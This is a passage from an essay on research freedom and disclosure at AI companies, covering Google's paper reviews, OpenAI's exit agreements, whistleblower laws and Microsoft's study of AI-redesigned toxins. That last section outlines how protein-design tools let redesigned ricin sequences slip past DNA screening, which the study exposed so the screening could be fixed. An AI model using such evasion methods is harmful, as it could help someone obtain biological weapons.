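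Within days of Gebru's departure, more than 1,400 Google employees and about 1,900 other people had signed a letter of protest, according to MIT Technology Review. Two weeks after she left, NPR (2020) reported that more than 2,600 employees had signed. The signatories demanded "an unequivocal commitment to research integrity and academic freedom" and clear guidelines on how Google would review research, in a passage reprinted in a petition by the campaign group No Tech For Tyrants. Gebru's former team wrote separately to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, to ask for her return at a higher level. According to Fortune (2020), they told him that their research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests and immediate revenue agendas".

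Mitchell publicly criticised Google's treatment of Gebru. Sources inside Google told Simonite that she had also run a script to retrieve notes documenting alleged discrimination from her company email account. Google suspended her in January 2021 and fired her on 19 February. It cited violations of its conduct and security policies, including "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees", in a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021). Mitchell said most of this was news to her, according to KTVZ's *Google is trying to end the controversy over its Ethical AI team*, and her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity.

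Mitchell's dismissal is weaker evidence about research freedom than the order to withdraw the paper, because a university could also discipline a professor who took colleagues' private data. Google said that investigators and a review committee had recommended action against her, but outsiders could not examine their evidence. If she had worked at a university, the 1915 committee would have wanted fellow scholars to hear her case.

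### How the "sensitive topics" review worked

Three weeks after Gebru left, a wider policy became public through Reuters' *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists' Research on 'Sensitive Topics'* (2020). The report drew on internal web pages, correspondence and interviews with staff, three of whom said that the policy had begun in June. The process went roughly like this:

1. Google kept a list of dozens of sensitive topics. It included bias in Google's own services, face analysis, the oil industry, China, self-driving vehicles and systems that recommend content.
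2. Researchers who wanted to work on one of these topics had to consult the legal, policy and public relations teams before they began.
3. The paper went through Google's standard review, which looks for trade secrets and similar problems, and through an additional round of scrutiny because of its topic.
4. Reviewers asked for changes and the authors revised. One paper took more than 100 emails.
5. In some cases a senior manager asked for further changes shortly before publication.

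Reuters could not determine whether Gebru's paper went through this process. The process differs from the two kinds of review that company scientists would already have known:

| | Check for trade secrets | Peer review | "Sensitive topics" review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reviews | The company | Other experts in the field | Lawyers, policy staff and public relations staff |
| Main question | Does the paper reveal confidential information? | Is the work sound and worth publishing? | Could the work cause ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal trouble? |
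| When | Before publication | After submission | Before the research begins, and again before publication |

Google's additional review allowed the company to object to a paper's conclusion itself. Checking for trade secrets doesn't require judging the conclusion, and peer reviewers should consider only whether the evidence supports it. Mitchell said that if Google blocked appropriate research on grounds "not in line with high-quality peer review", it had a serious problem of censorship.

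Reuters found three papers that reviewers had asked authors to soften. The first was about recommendation systems such as YouTube's. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but not to hide from the real challenges. The draft included concerns that the technology can promote disinformation and lead to unfair results and too little diversity of content. The published version says that it can promote accurate information, fairness and diversity of content. The authors also removed every reference to Google products. In the second paper, on translation, the authors toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate.

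The third paper, *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, has the most to do with hazardous research. It shows that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, including a page from a Harry Potter novel. After the company's reviews, the researchers removed a passage on how this could infringe copyright or break European privacy law. Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, complained in an internal email that the lawyers' changes to a paper on language models had played down the problems and removed references to Google's own technology. He compared the intervention to "Big Brother stepping in". Reuters reported in *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* that such an email detailed edits to *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*. The paper still explains how to extract the data, so the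 lawyers' edits do not appear to have been aimed at stopping attackers.

Some of this has an innocent explanation, since computer scientists aren't experts in copyright law and a company's lawyers will naturally object when its staff publish legal conclusions that a plaintiff could quote. That doesn't explain why a list of risks in the recommendation paper became a list of benefits.

### Google's defence and its later rules

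Google declined to comment on the first Reuters report. On an internal page, it justified the policy by saying that "seemingly inoffensive projects raise ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues". Dean wrote that Google had approved dozens of papers by Gebru and her colleagues, and that papers often need changes or turn out to be unsuitable. A spokesman said that Google had "hundreds of people working on responsible AI, with 200+ publications in the last year", according to Bloomberg's *Google Turmoil Exposes Cracks Long in Making for Top AI Watchdog*. These figures show that Google let its staff publish a great deal about the risks of AI, but not what the staff had to leave out.

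In February 2021 Dean told staff that the "sensitive topics" review "is and was confusing". He asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director and Cambridge professor, to clarify the rules. Ghahramani said that Google needed to become comfortable with the discomfort of self-critical research. Another executive promised a smoother and more consistent process by mid-year, according to *Google reportedly promises change to research team after high-profile firings* (2021). But a Google source told Simonite that future projects on sensitive or commercial topics would need more input from lawyers and product teams. Researchers might therefore have had clearer rules but less control over their papers.

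By 2025 the concern had shifted from Google's reputation towards its competitive position. In April, the Financial Times reported, based on interviews with current and former staff, that Google DeepMind had made it harder to publish research. (Google formed this laboratory in 2023 by merging Google Brain with DeepMind, its London-based AI company.) Papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic had to wait six months before publication. Former researchers said that managers were most reluctant to release work that rivals could exploit or that made Gemini, Google's main AI model, compare badly with its competitors. The company had also reportedly blocked a paper on weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT because publishing it might have seemed hostile. A person close to Google DeepMind denied that it blocks papers on security flaws and said that it publishes them under a responsible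 disclosure policy, which normally means telling the affected company first.

Dean left Google in 2026 to start a company with colleagues who wanted "the freedom" of a startup, according to a news report quoted in *Why I Left Google DeepMind* (2026). His departure does not reduce the competition that gives Google a reason to hold papers back.

### Telling secrecy from caution

Outsiders can't easily tell why Google DeepMind has delayed a paper. A fixed delay of six months looks commercial, because a technical lead loses value over time, whereas a dangerous method doesn't become safe on a schedule. But security researchers also hold back findings for a fixed period while someone fixes the flaw. Either reason could have applied to the ChatGPT paper.

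The published literature gives only indirect evidence. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) examined 1,178 papers on AI safety and reliability from five companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. They found that company research focused increasingly on testing and adjusting models before release, while attention to problems in use, such as bias, had declined. Only 4 percent of the company papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation and medical or financial uses, but the university figure was also low, at 6 percent. They warn that companies increasingly keep findings internal, but a count of published papers can't show whether a study is missing because a company suppressed it or because nobody did it.

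Knowing which parts of a paper the reviewers removed would help show why they removed them. A company worried about hazards would cut the instructions but keep the finding, and it would apply the same rule to results that flatter it. It would also have a reason to offer managed access to the full work, while a company guarding a commercial secret would have a reason to refuse. In the Google cases, the public learned what the reviewers had changed only because employees leaked drafts and emails. In *On Google and Intellectual Freedom*, an outside researcher admitted to being "completely lost" about how to read work from Google Brain after Gebru's departure.

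In April 2021 several academics, founding editors of a new AI ethics journal, therefore proposed that industry researchers disclose who vetted their work and how. A group of Google employees went further and urged conferences to refuse papers that corporate lawyers had edited, according to VentureBeat's *Google employee group urges Congress to strengthen whistleblower protections for AI researchers*. Their rule would have excluded the paper on extracting training data, which was valuable even after the lawyers' edits. Disclosure seems the better remedy, because readers would know to be careful and could still read the research.

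### Whose freedom Google can claim

Gebru and her colleagues had chosen their own question, and outsiders could check their survey against the studies it cited. They claimed academic freedom for themselves, against Google. They lacked, and were asking for, permission to publish a result that Google disliked. Google's order would also have made their interests harder to see, since it gave Gebru the option of publishing without the Google authors' names. The published version lists Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". Bender (2022) credits three more Google colleagues in her slides, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, but the paper does not list them as authors.

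If Google opposed a safety law on the ground that the law violated academic freedom, it would be claiming a freedom that it treats as its own to grant or withhold. Its claim would therefore fail the conditions on unwelcome results and on whose freedom is at stake. The events of 2020 wouldn't make the law any better, though, and a government that suppressed the "Stochastic Parrots" paper would have wronged its authors too. Mitchell told executives in 2020 that publishing the paper would strengthen the argument that Google could police itself.

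Google could reply that it pays for the work and may direct it, as both the 1915 committee and Beiter would allow. It had no duty to employ critics of its technology, and if it had to publish whatever they wrote, it might employ fewer of them. This is a good defence of Google's right to manage its laboratory, but it doesn't answer the committee's objection to false colours. Google said on its website that its scientists had "substantial" freedom, and it recruited top scientists with promises of research freedom, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. If it dropped those promises, it could edit papers as it liked without misleading anyone, but it would then have to oppose regulation as a business.

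## OpenAI's exit agreements and warnings from company staff

Google's review applied only to current employees. Former employees could criticise the company in public, as Gebru did after Google ended her employment. Before May 2024, most people who left OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, signed exit agreements that barred them from criticising it in public.

### How the exit agreements worked

A researcher who joins an AI company normally signs a nondisclosure agreement and must keep the company's secrets even after she leaves. She may not reveal how the company trained a model or what an unpublished test found. She may still tell a newspaper that the company is reckless, because giving that opinion doesn't reveal a secret.

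A non-disparagement clause also bars an employee from expressing negative opinions of the company. Companies usually ask for one when an employee leaves, in a document that also waives any legal claims she has against the company. If she signs and then criticises the company, it can sue her. She doesn't have to sign, so companies often offer money in return, such as severance pay.

OpenAI's exit agreement instead put at risk pay that employees had already earned. Staff at startups take much of their pay as equity, a share in the company that becomes theirs, or "vests", in stages. On 17 May 2024 Kelsey Piper of Vox reported that people could lose all their vested equity if they refused to sign the agreement, or if they signed it and later broke it. The agreement forbade them to criticise OpenAI "for the rest of their lives", she wrote in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison quotes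 on his blog. It also forbade them to acknowledge that the agreement existed.

Vox then published some of the documents. Under their terms, a departing employee had 60 days to sign a general release or lose the vested equity, but in two cases OpenAI sent papers that expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to get legal advice, an OpenAI representative replied that the agreement had to be signed within the seven days. A representative warned another employee that refusing to sign "could impact your equity". When one former employee held out and hired a lawyer, OpenAI said he could keep his equity but threatened to exclude him from future tender offers, the occasional sales in which staff of a private company can sell their shares for cash.

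In the model by Aghion and colleagues, a firm pays its scientists extra to give up their freedom. OpenAI's departing staff gave up more of their freedom but received nothing new in return.

The ban on mentioning the agreement also misled people outside OpenAI. A legislator who noticed that former employees never criticised the company might have concluded that they had no complaints. She would have given their silence less weight if she had known about the agreement, but those who signed it had promised not to disclose it. *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, a case study by AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, cites an estimate that more than 500 people may have signed.

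### What Daniel Kokotajlo stood to lose

Kokotajlo had worked at OpenAI for two years, mainly on forecasting, and resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was neglecting safety. He refused to sign the exit agreement. In May he wrote on the forum LessWrong that the equity he had given up made up about 85 percent of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

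Those two figures are enough to work out his position roughly. If $1.7 million was 85 percent of the family's wealth, the total was $2 million and everything else they owned came to $300,000. (With the higher estimate, the remainder is about $350,000.) At the lower estimate, his choices looked like this:

| Choice | Equity | Other wealth | Freedom to criticise OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sign | $1.7 million | $0.3 million | None, for life |
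| Refuse, and OpenAI cancels the equity | Nothing | $0.3 million | Yes, except for confidential information |
| Refuse, and OpenAI keeps him out of tender offers | $1.7 million on paper, with no clear way to sell it | $0.3 million | Yes, except for confidential information |

The threat could work even on someone who doubted that OpenAI would carry it out. If he had put the chance at one in four, his expected loss would have been $425,000, more than everything else the family owned. He also couldn't easily find out how OpenAI had treated earlier refusals, since people who had signed were not allowed to discuss the agreement.

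Kokotajlo wasn't sure what he wanted to say, and he wrote that media attention scared him a little. But he wanted to keep his ability to criticise the company in future, and he had risked most of his family's wealth to do so. He was "still not completely free to speak", he wrote, because he was still bound by the confidentiality agreement from his first day, which kept him from disclosing much of the evidence for his opinions.

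### OpenAI's retraction

The day after the Vox report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, posted that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He apologised for the provision and said he hadn't known about it. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff that the provision had been there since 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

The documents make these accounts hard to accept in full. Kwon had signed a letter requiring departing employees to sign a release within 60 days to keep their equity. Altman had signed the 2023 incorporation papers of the company that holds the equity, and those papers gave OpenAI wide powers to cancel it. Executives sometimes sign long documents without reading them closely, so his signature doesn't prove that he knew about those powers. Todor Markov, a former OpenAI researcher, later accused Altman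 in a court declaration of lying to employees about how much he knew. According to Fortune (2025), Markov filed the declaration with a brief from 12 former employees in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. By then he worked for Anthropic, a direct competitor, so his testimony calls for some caution.

On 23 May OpenAI wrote to former employees that it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested equity, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. In a statement that NBC Los Angeles printed, it promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and to release people from existing ones "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". Under a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee. Employees who could negotiate such a promise were probably fairly senior, so the exception may have kept some of the best-informed critics quiet. Bloomberg's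 *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company had released a majority of past employees.

Anthropic's standard severance agreements had contained terms similar to OpenAI's, which became public in July 2024. A co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that Anthropic had been removing them since 1 June and wouldn't enforce the old ones. According to AIWI, the January 2026 edition of an index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, gave Anthropic 10 points out of 10 for stating that its agreements can't prevent staff from reporting safety concerns. OpenAI and Google got 7, while Meta, xAI and three Chinese companies got 0 because they had disclosed no such protection. These policies are all voluntary, and companies can withdraw them.

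### The "Right to Warn" letter

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies, eleven from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Seven signed by name, including Kokotajlo, and six signed anonymously. Of the five who still worked for one of the companies, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The academic computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

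The signatories asked advanced AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. The company won't make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and won't punish such criticism by interfering with vested equity.
2. It will set up a verifiably anonymous way for current and former staff to raise concerns with its board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
3. It will support open criticism and let staff raise concerns with the public as well, provided that they protect trade secrets.
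4. It won't retaliate against people who publicly disclose confidential information about risks after other processes have failed.

They argued that AI companies know a great deal about the dangers of their systems that outsiders don't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. Until governments oversee the companies effectively, they said, current and former staff are among the few people who can hold the companies to account. In their view, ordinary whistleblower laws don't help much because they cover illegal conduct, and many of the risks come from conduct that is legal. The letter doesn't appeal to academic freedom, but its argument is close to Wilholt's political one, that citizens need knowledge which powerful actors have reason to suppress. It also meets the condition that the freedom should belong to the researchers, since they claimed it against the companies' owners.

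The signatories asked for less freedom than a professor has, since they didn't demand to choose their research or publish all of it, and they accepted that trade secrets should stay secret. The fourth principle is the contentious one because somebody has to decide when the other processes have failed. A company will worry that an employee who loses an argument will claim the process failed and go to the press, perhaps with details that help rivals or attackers. The signatories partly addressed this by agreeing to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once an adequate anonymous channel exists, to use it first. An employee can also give the warning but leave out the method, as with dangerous papers.

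The letter came with few specific accusations. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint by Kokotajlo in the accompanying New York Times article. He said some employees believed that Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Perhaps the signatories had little more to report, or their confidentiality agreements prevented them from saying more. The signatories' main complaint was that outsiders could not tell.

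OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record and that "rigorous debate is crucial", and pointed to a hotline for anonymous concerns. Google didn't respond to requests for comment.

### The complaint to the securities regulator

OpenAI whistleblowers asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US regulator of financial markets, to enforce its rules against agreements that discourage employees or investors from reporting concerns to regulators, according to ABC News' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees*. Their complaint became public in July 2024. They could challenge the contracts under existing law without having to show that OpenAI's technology was dangerous.

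On 1 August, Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has worked on whistleblower law for years, followed up by asking Altman whether OpenAI had changed its agreements and how many SEC investigations it had faced (Grassley, 2024). He also asked how often employees had asked to disclose information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had let them. The last question suggests he suspected that staff needed OpenAI's permission to report the company.

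Nobody has publicly disclosed whether the SEC acted on the complaint. Even a successful complaint would have protected mainly people who talk to regulators. The SEC's job is to protect investors, so a researcher who thinks a model is dangerous but that her employer hasn't misled investors would have little to report to it.

### New protections in California and Congress

California went further with SB 53, a 2025 law on the developers of the most powerful models, which took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It bars these developers from using contracts or policies to stop a "covered employee" from making a report when the employee has reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or that the company has broken the law. Large developers must also give covered employees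 an anonymous way to report such dangers internally, according to the bill digest on CalMatters, and an employee who sues successfully can recover lawyer's fees. The company must give the person who made the report monthly updates and send its officers and directors quarterly summaries, according to Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* (2025).

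SB 53 covers only part of what the signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter wanted:

| Request in the letter | SB 53 |
|---|---|
| No contracts that forbid criticism about risks | No contracts that stop covered employees from reporting catastrophic dangers or violations to the authorities or inside the company |
| An anonymous channel to the board, regulators and an independent body | An anonymous channel inside the company, with summaries to directors |
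| Freedom to raise concerns with the public | No specific protection for going to the public or the press |
| No retaliation for public disclosure after other processes fail | No equivalent |

The definition of a covered employee is also narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes a covered employee as someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risks of critical safety incidents. That includes a member of a safety team, but an engineer who notices something alarming while making a model faster may not qualify. Luskin (2025), in *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, nevertheless welcomed the secure reporting channel and the duty to tell employees about their rights. These provisions may matter most to people who would otherwise assume their contracts forbid any report.

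A dispute from January 2026 shows the limits of this protection. OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, present the case as part of a pattern but concede that almost nobody can prove retaliation. SB 53 makes retaliation easier to prove by shifting part of the burden to the employer, but her concerns, as reported, were probably too far from catastrophic risk for the law's protections to apply.

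Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), on 15 May 2025 with three Democratic and two Republican co-sponsors. It would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an "AI security vulnerability", such as a lapse that lets a foreign entity steal a model, or an "AI violation". A violation could be a breach of federal law on AI or a company's failure to respond adequately to a specific danger, even if that failure broke no existing law. The bill would also make agreements that waive these rights unenforceable, let whistleblowers go to court instead of private arbitration, and allow double back pay.

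Twenty-two groups endorsed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In late September 2026, Senator Grassley tried to pass the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that fails if a single senator objects. It was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), and will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the session ends in January 2027. A House draft from June 2026 also contained whistleblower protections, but it would, for three years, override state laws on how companies develop models, according to Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal*. The draft was later split into separate bills, none of which had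 reached the House floor by mid-September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

### OpenAI's economists

Whistleblower laws do little for a researcher whose findings are unwelcome but reveal no danger or violation. In December 2025 Wired reported, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on the harm AI might do to the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left partly for this reason. One of them, Tom Cunningham, told colleagues in a parting message that the team was torn between rigorous analysis and advocating for the company. Kwon replied in an internal memo that OpenAI was more than a research institution and that, because it was putting AI into the world, it should also take responsibility for the outcomes and build solutions. OpenAI defended the team's work as rigorous and said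 it had expanded its economic research.

Kwon's reply reasonably describes a company's purpose, but it gives no reason to withhold a result. A study predicting heavy job losses would help legislators and be no use to an attacker, so preventing misuse could not justify withholding it. The case resembles Google's documented order to withdraw the "Stochastic Parrots" paper, but the account of the OpenAI team rests largely on anonymous sources. If those sources are right, the economists' position at OpenAI did not meet the condition that researchers may publish results their employer dislikes. An exit agreement without a non-disparagement clause at least lets such a researcher explain why she left.

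### The "Pacing the Frontier" statement

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a request for government action. It had 1,134 signatories at launch (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*) and later 1,386. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta's AI division, and a co-founder of Google DeepMind. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed it.

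The signatories worry about automated AI research, in which AI systems do much of the work of building their successors. They believe this could speed up progress until people can no longer understand or control the results. Society might then need more time, but each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signatories ask the US government to back an international effort to create technical and governance tools the world could use to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

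They don't ask for a pause or propose a limit on any present model, and they don't specify the tools or who would decide when to use them. Shivam, in *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*, quotes OpenAI's view that the world could at some point need to pace AI's advance. That view doesn't commit the company to anything today.

Signing this statement carried very little risk. In 2026 an employee of OpenAI or Anthropic could sign alongside her bosses and with the company's approval, whereas four of the five current employees who signed the "Right to Warn" letter hid their names. Some readers will still take the statement as expert testimony against interest, because the signatories earn their living from AI, many presumably own equity whose value depends on its progress, and they see systems that outsiders don't. People usually have reason to believe someone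 who asks for limits on her own work, but Kokotajlo's refusal is much better evidence of sincerity because he expected to lose most of his family's wealth by refusing.

A more suspicious reading is that leading companies want rules that suit them. They would have a large say in designing any tools, since they know the technology best, and a rule that binds everyone removes the main risk of slowing down, that rivals will overtake them. How much the leaders would gain depends on the rule. Suppose that a leading company's best model scores 100 on some scale, a rival's scores 70, and both improve by 10 points a month, so the rival is three months behind. A ceiling of 110 would stop the leader after one month and let the rival draw level after four. A speed limit of 2 points a month for everyone would keep the rival 30 points behind and increase its lag from three months to 15. A mandatory $10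 million audit of every model would barely affect the leading companies but might force a small laboratory to give up.

The request is compatible with all three rules, so we can't tell from it which reading is right. The signatories also include people at smaller firms, such as John Schulman of Thinking Machines and Ilya Sutskever of Safe Superintelligence, who would have less to gain from a rule that protected the largest companies. Sutskever wrote in his comment that "a bad implementation can make things worse", and Shivam reports that some signatories warned against favouring a handful of large companies. Both readings could also be true. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally, and someone who believes that can sincerely want a common rule that also helps their employer. The details of a proposed rule, and whether the companies still support a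 version that would make them lose their lead, would be better evidence of their motives than the statement.

Even so, the statement makes it harder to assume that AI researchers resist limits on their own work. In 2024 company staff had also signed a letter supporting SB 1047, a California safety bill that several of their employers opposed. Signing that letter took more independence than signing a statement the employer endorsed. The signatures aren't good evidence of what most researchers think, because the signatories chose themselves, not all of them are researchers, and there is no count of the people who declined. Some prominent scientists disagree strongly, including Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, who attacked the call for a slowdown. But a company that opposes a limit in the name of its researchers' freedom can no longer assume they agree, and legislators can reasonably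 ask whether it has consulted them.

A researcher who objects to a limit could still claim academic freedom even if all her colleagues had signed, because academic freedom is supposed to protect people whose views are unpopular in their own profession. She would have to make the claim for herself and explain why her freedom to do the work outweighs the danger her colleagues see in it.

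## Microsoft's study of AI-designed toxins

The researchers at Google and OpenAI wanted to publish or say things that their employers disliked. At Microsoft in 2023, the difficulty was that a result might help someone obtain a toxin. Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, and his colleagues kept the result confidential while other organisations repaired the weakness they had found. They then published it in *Science* in October 2025.

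### What the study tested

Biologists who need a particular piece of DNA usually order it from a synthesis company. Before making it, the company runs the order through screening software, most of which flags sequences that resemble known toxins or pathogens. AI protein-design tools can rewrite a protein so that it no longer resembles the original but may still do the same thing. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* compares this to paraphrasing a sentence.

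Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann, a Microsoft scientist, used such tools to produce thousands of redesigned versions of ricin, a highly potent toxin, which existed only as sequences on a computer. Two large synthesis companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, helped test the sequences, which passed through the existing filters. Jacob Beal works at RTX BBN Technologies, which makes one of the screening programs. The program caught almost none of the 10,000 versions of a toxin that he ran through it, according to *Preventing the next bioweapon* (2025), an article in MIT's student newspaper, The Tech.

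Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) report the full study in *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*. It covered a range of dangerous proteins and four screening programs, and in outline it had four steps:

1. The team redesigned proteins of concern on a computer, along with harmless proteins as a control.
2. They estimated which of the redesigned versions were most likely to work like the originals.
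3. They checked which versions the screening programs flagged.
4. The makers of the programs updated them, and the team repeated the test.

The harmless proteins were necessary because a program that flagged every order would catch every toxin but be useless to a synthesis company. Before the updates, the programs could not reliably detect the redesigned sequences. Afterwards, they missed only a small fraction of the potentially hazardous ones, according to WBHM's *AI designs for dangerous DNA can slip past biosecurity measures, study shows*.

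The study's main limit is that nobody made the proteins, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues later tested the approach in a laboratory, using harmless proteins in place of toxins, in *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*. Their results suggest that the design tools may not yet be good enough to produce proteins that both work and evade the updated software. That is reassuring, but it isn't a fully independent check, because Wittmann, Horvitz and James Diggans of Twist worked on both studies.

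In July 2026, largely the same team published a harder test of the updated programs in *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools* (Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues, 2026). Two of the four programs held up without further changes, and upgraded versions of the other two did better than before. The team also warned that sequence-based screening will fail if AI becomes able to design working proteins that barely resemble natural ones.

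Michael Cohen, of the University of California, Berkeley, called the original study's test "weak" and said that the patched programs "fail a lot", according to the technology site Fudzilla. He also doubted that checks on DNA orders could ever be a dependable barrier. Adam Clore of Integrated DNA Technologies, one of the study's authors, answered that synthesis is still the most practical place to stop someone. The updates can only help if synthesis companies use them, and an open letter reproduced in GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* asks American lawmakers to make screening compulsory.

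### Two years of confidential work

Horvitz and Wittmann had prepared their first results for a workshop on AI safety at the University of Washington in October 2023. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, came with a copy of the paper and advised Horvitz that he probably didn't want to distribute it. There is no sign that McKelvey gave an order.

The team then told the people who could fix the problem first, as computer-security researchers do when they find a "zero-day", a previously unknown flaw in a program. Horvitz consulted Microsoft's security staff about how to apply this practice to biology. His team brought in makers of screening software, synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and spent ten months on tests and repairs. Horvitz wrote in Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* that they delayed public disclosure until the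 protections were in place and widely adopted. The six-month delay that Google DeepMind reportedly imposed on strategic papers did not depend on any protections being in place.

Deciding whom to tell was awkward. Beal thought anyone with the tools and expertise to repeat the experiment within a few hours might as well be included, since secrecy would protect nothing, while everyone else could wait. The secrecy was also partial because the team released a preprint, a paper not yet peer reviewed, in December 2024. Microsoft lists it under a title that includes the phrase "process, results, and recommendations", so interested outsiders could read about the project about ten months before *Science* published it.

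### Peer review and managed access

*Science* rejected the first version of the paper because it described the study too vaguely for anyone to reproduce. Horvitz wasn't surprised, since he wanted to keep the wrong people from reproducing it. He and his colleagues had already asked government agencies and biosecurity experts how much to publish. Some advised full transparency so that others could build on the work, and some advised restraint.

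As a compromise, the team published the findings openly and put sensitive data and code under managed access. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit in Geneva, runs the system. The team sorted the material into tiers by hazard, from low-risk summaries to the most sensitive software. Applicants must give IBBIS their identity, affiliation and intended use of the material. A committee of biosecurity experts then decides whether each applicant is a legitimate scientist with a relevant project. Approved applicants must sign an agreement that includes nondisclosure terms before they receive anything.

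The arrangement also lets IBBIS declassify the material once it is no longer dangerous, and provides for a trusted successor if IBBIS closes. An endowment from Horvitz's team pays for the arrangement. Before this, as far as Microsoft knows, no leading journal had formally endorsed tiered access to manage dangerous information.

Managed access is compatible with UNESCO's idea of open science, but it makes access harder for people outside well-known institutions. A student at a small university, or a programmer with no affiliation, may have a good reason to see the code but struggle to prove it. For this reason, *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, a proposal from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), makes equitable access one of its two central principles. The other is that access should depend on how risky the tool is.

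Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, had published a similar warning in 2022. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery*, Fabio Urbina and colleagues reported that software they normally used to look for medicines could also propose poisons. In under six hours it produced 40,000 candidate molecules that it rated as highly toxic, including the nerve agent VX. They ran the test for a conference on new technologies and chemical and biological weapons, and they made none of the molecules. Their short commentary urged other drug designers to think about misuse. No software update could have fixed this problem, so waiting to publish would have achieved much less than it did for Microsoft, whose team had a defence to repair and could test whether the repair worked.

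### How the study fares on the five conditions

Horvitz chose the question himself, but he is a senior executive, so his freedom to pick a topic is weak evidence of what a junior scientist at Microsoft may work on.

It is harder to tell whether he could have published something that Microsoft disliked. The study embarrassed the makers of screening software, though several of their employees co-wrote it. It reflected well on Microsoft, because its scientists had found a danger and helped remove it, and the failures were in other companies' products. A study that found a comparable weakness in a Microsoft product would be a much better test.

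Outsiders could check this study more than they usually can check hazardous company research. The reviewers at *Science* were independent enough to refuse a paper that nobody could reproduce, and qualified scientists can now apply for the data. But IBBIS, which runs the access scheme, isn't a complete outsider, because its employee Tessa Alexanian is an author of the study and the study team funds the scheme. The endowment probably makes IBBIS more independent than a yearly grant would, since the team can't threaten to withhold the next payment. The nondisclosure terms are reasonable if they cover only dangerous details, but they would undermine the purpose of access if they prevented a scientist from announcing that the updated software still fails.

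The paper lists its authors' employers, so their interests are fairly visible. Only one of the twelve, Nicole Wheeler of the University of Birmingham, worked at a university. Most of the others worked for Microsoft or for organisations that make screening software or sell DNA. Diggans was a vice president at Twist and chaired the synthesis industry's biosecurity consortium. People in these positions understand the problem best, and they also benefit if the public believes it is under control.

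Neither the researchers nor Microsoft claimed academic freedom against a government, so the question of which of them held it hardly arose. The team asked officials for advice and accepted limits on what it published. Because officials were closely involved in the study, Microsoft would need a further argument if it ever cited the study as a reason to exempt its laboratories from regulation.

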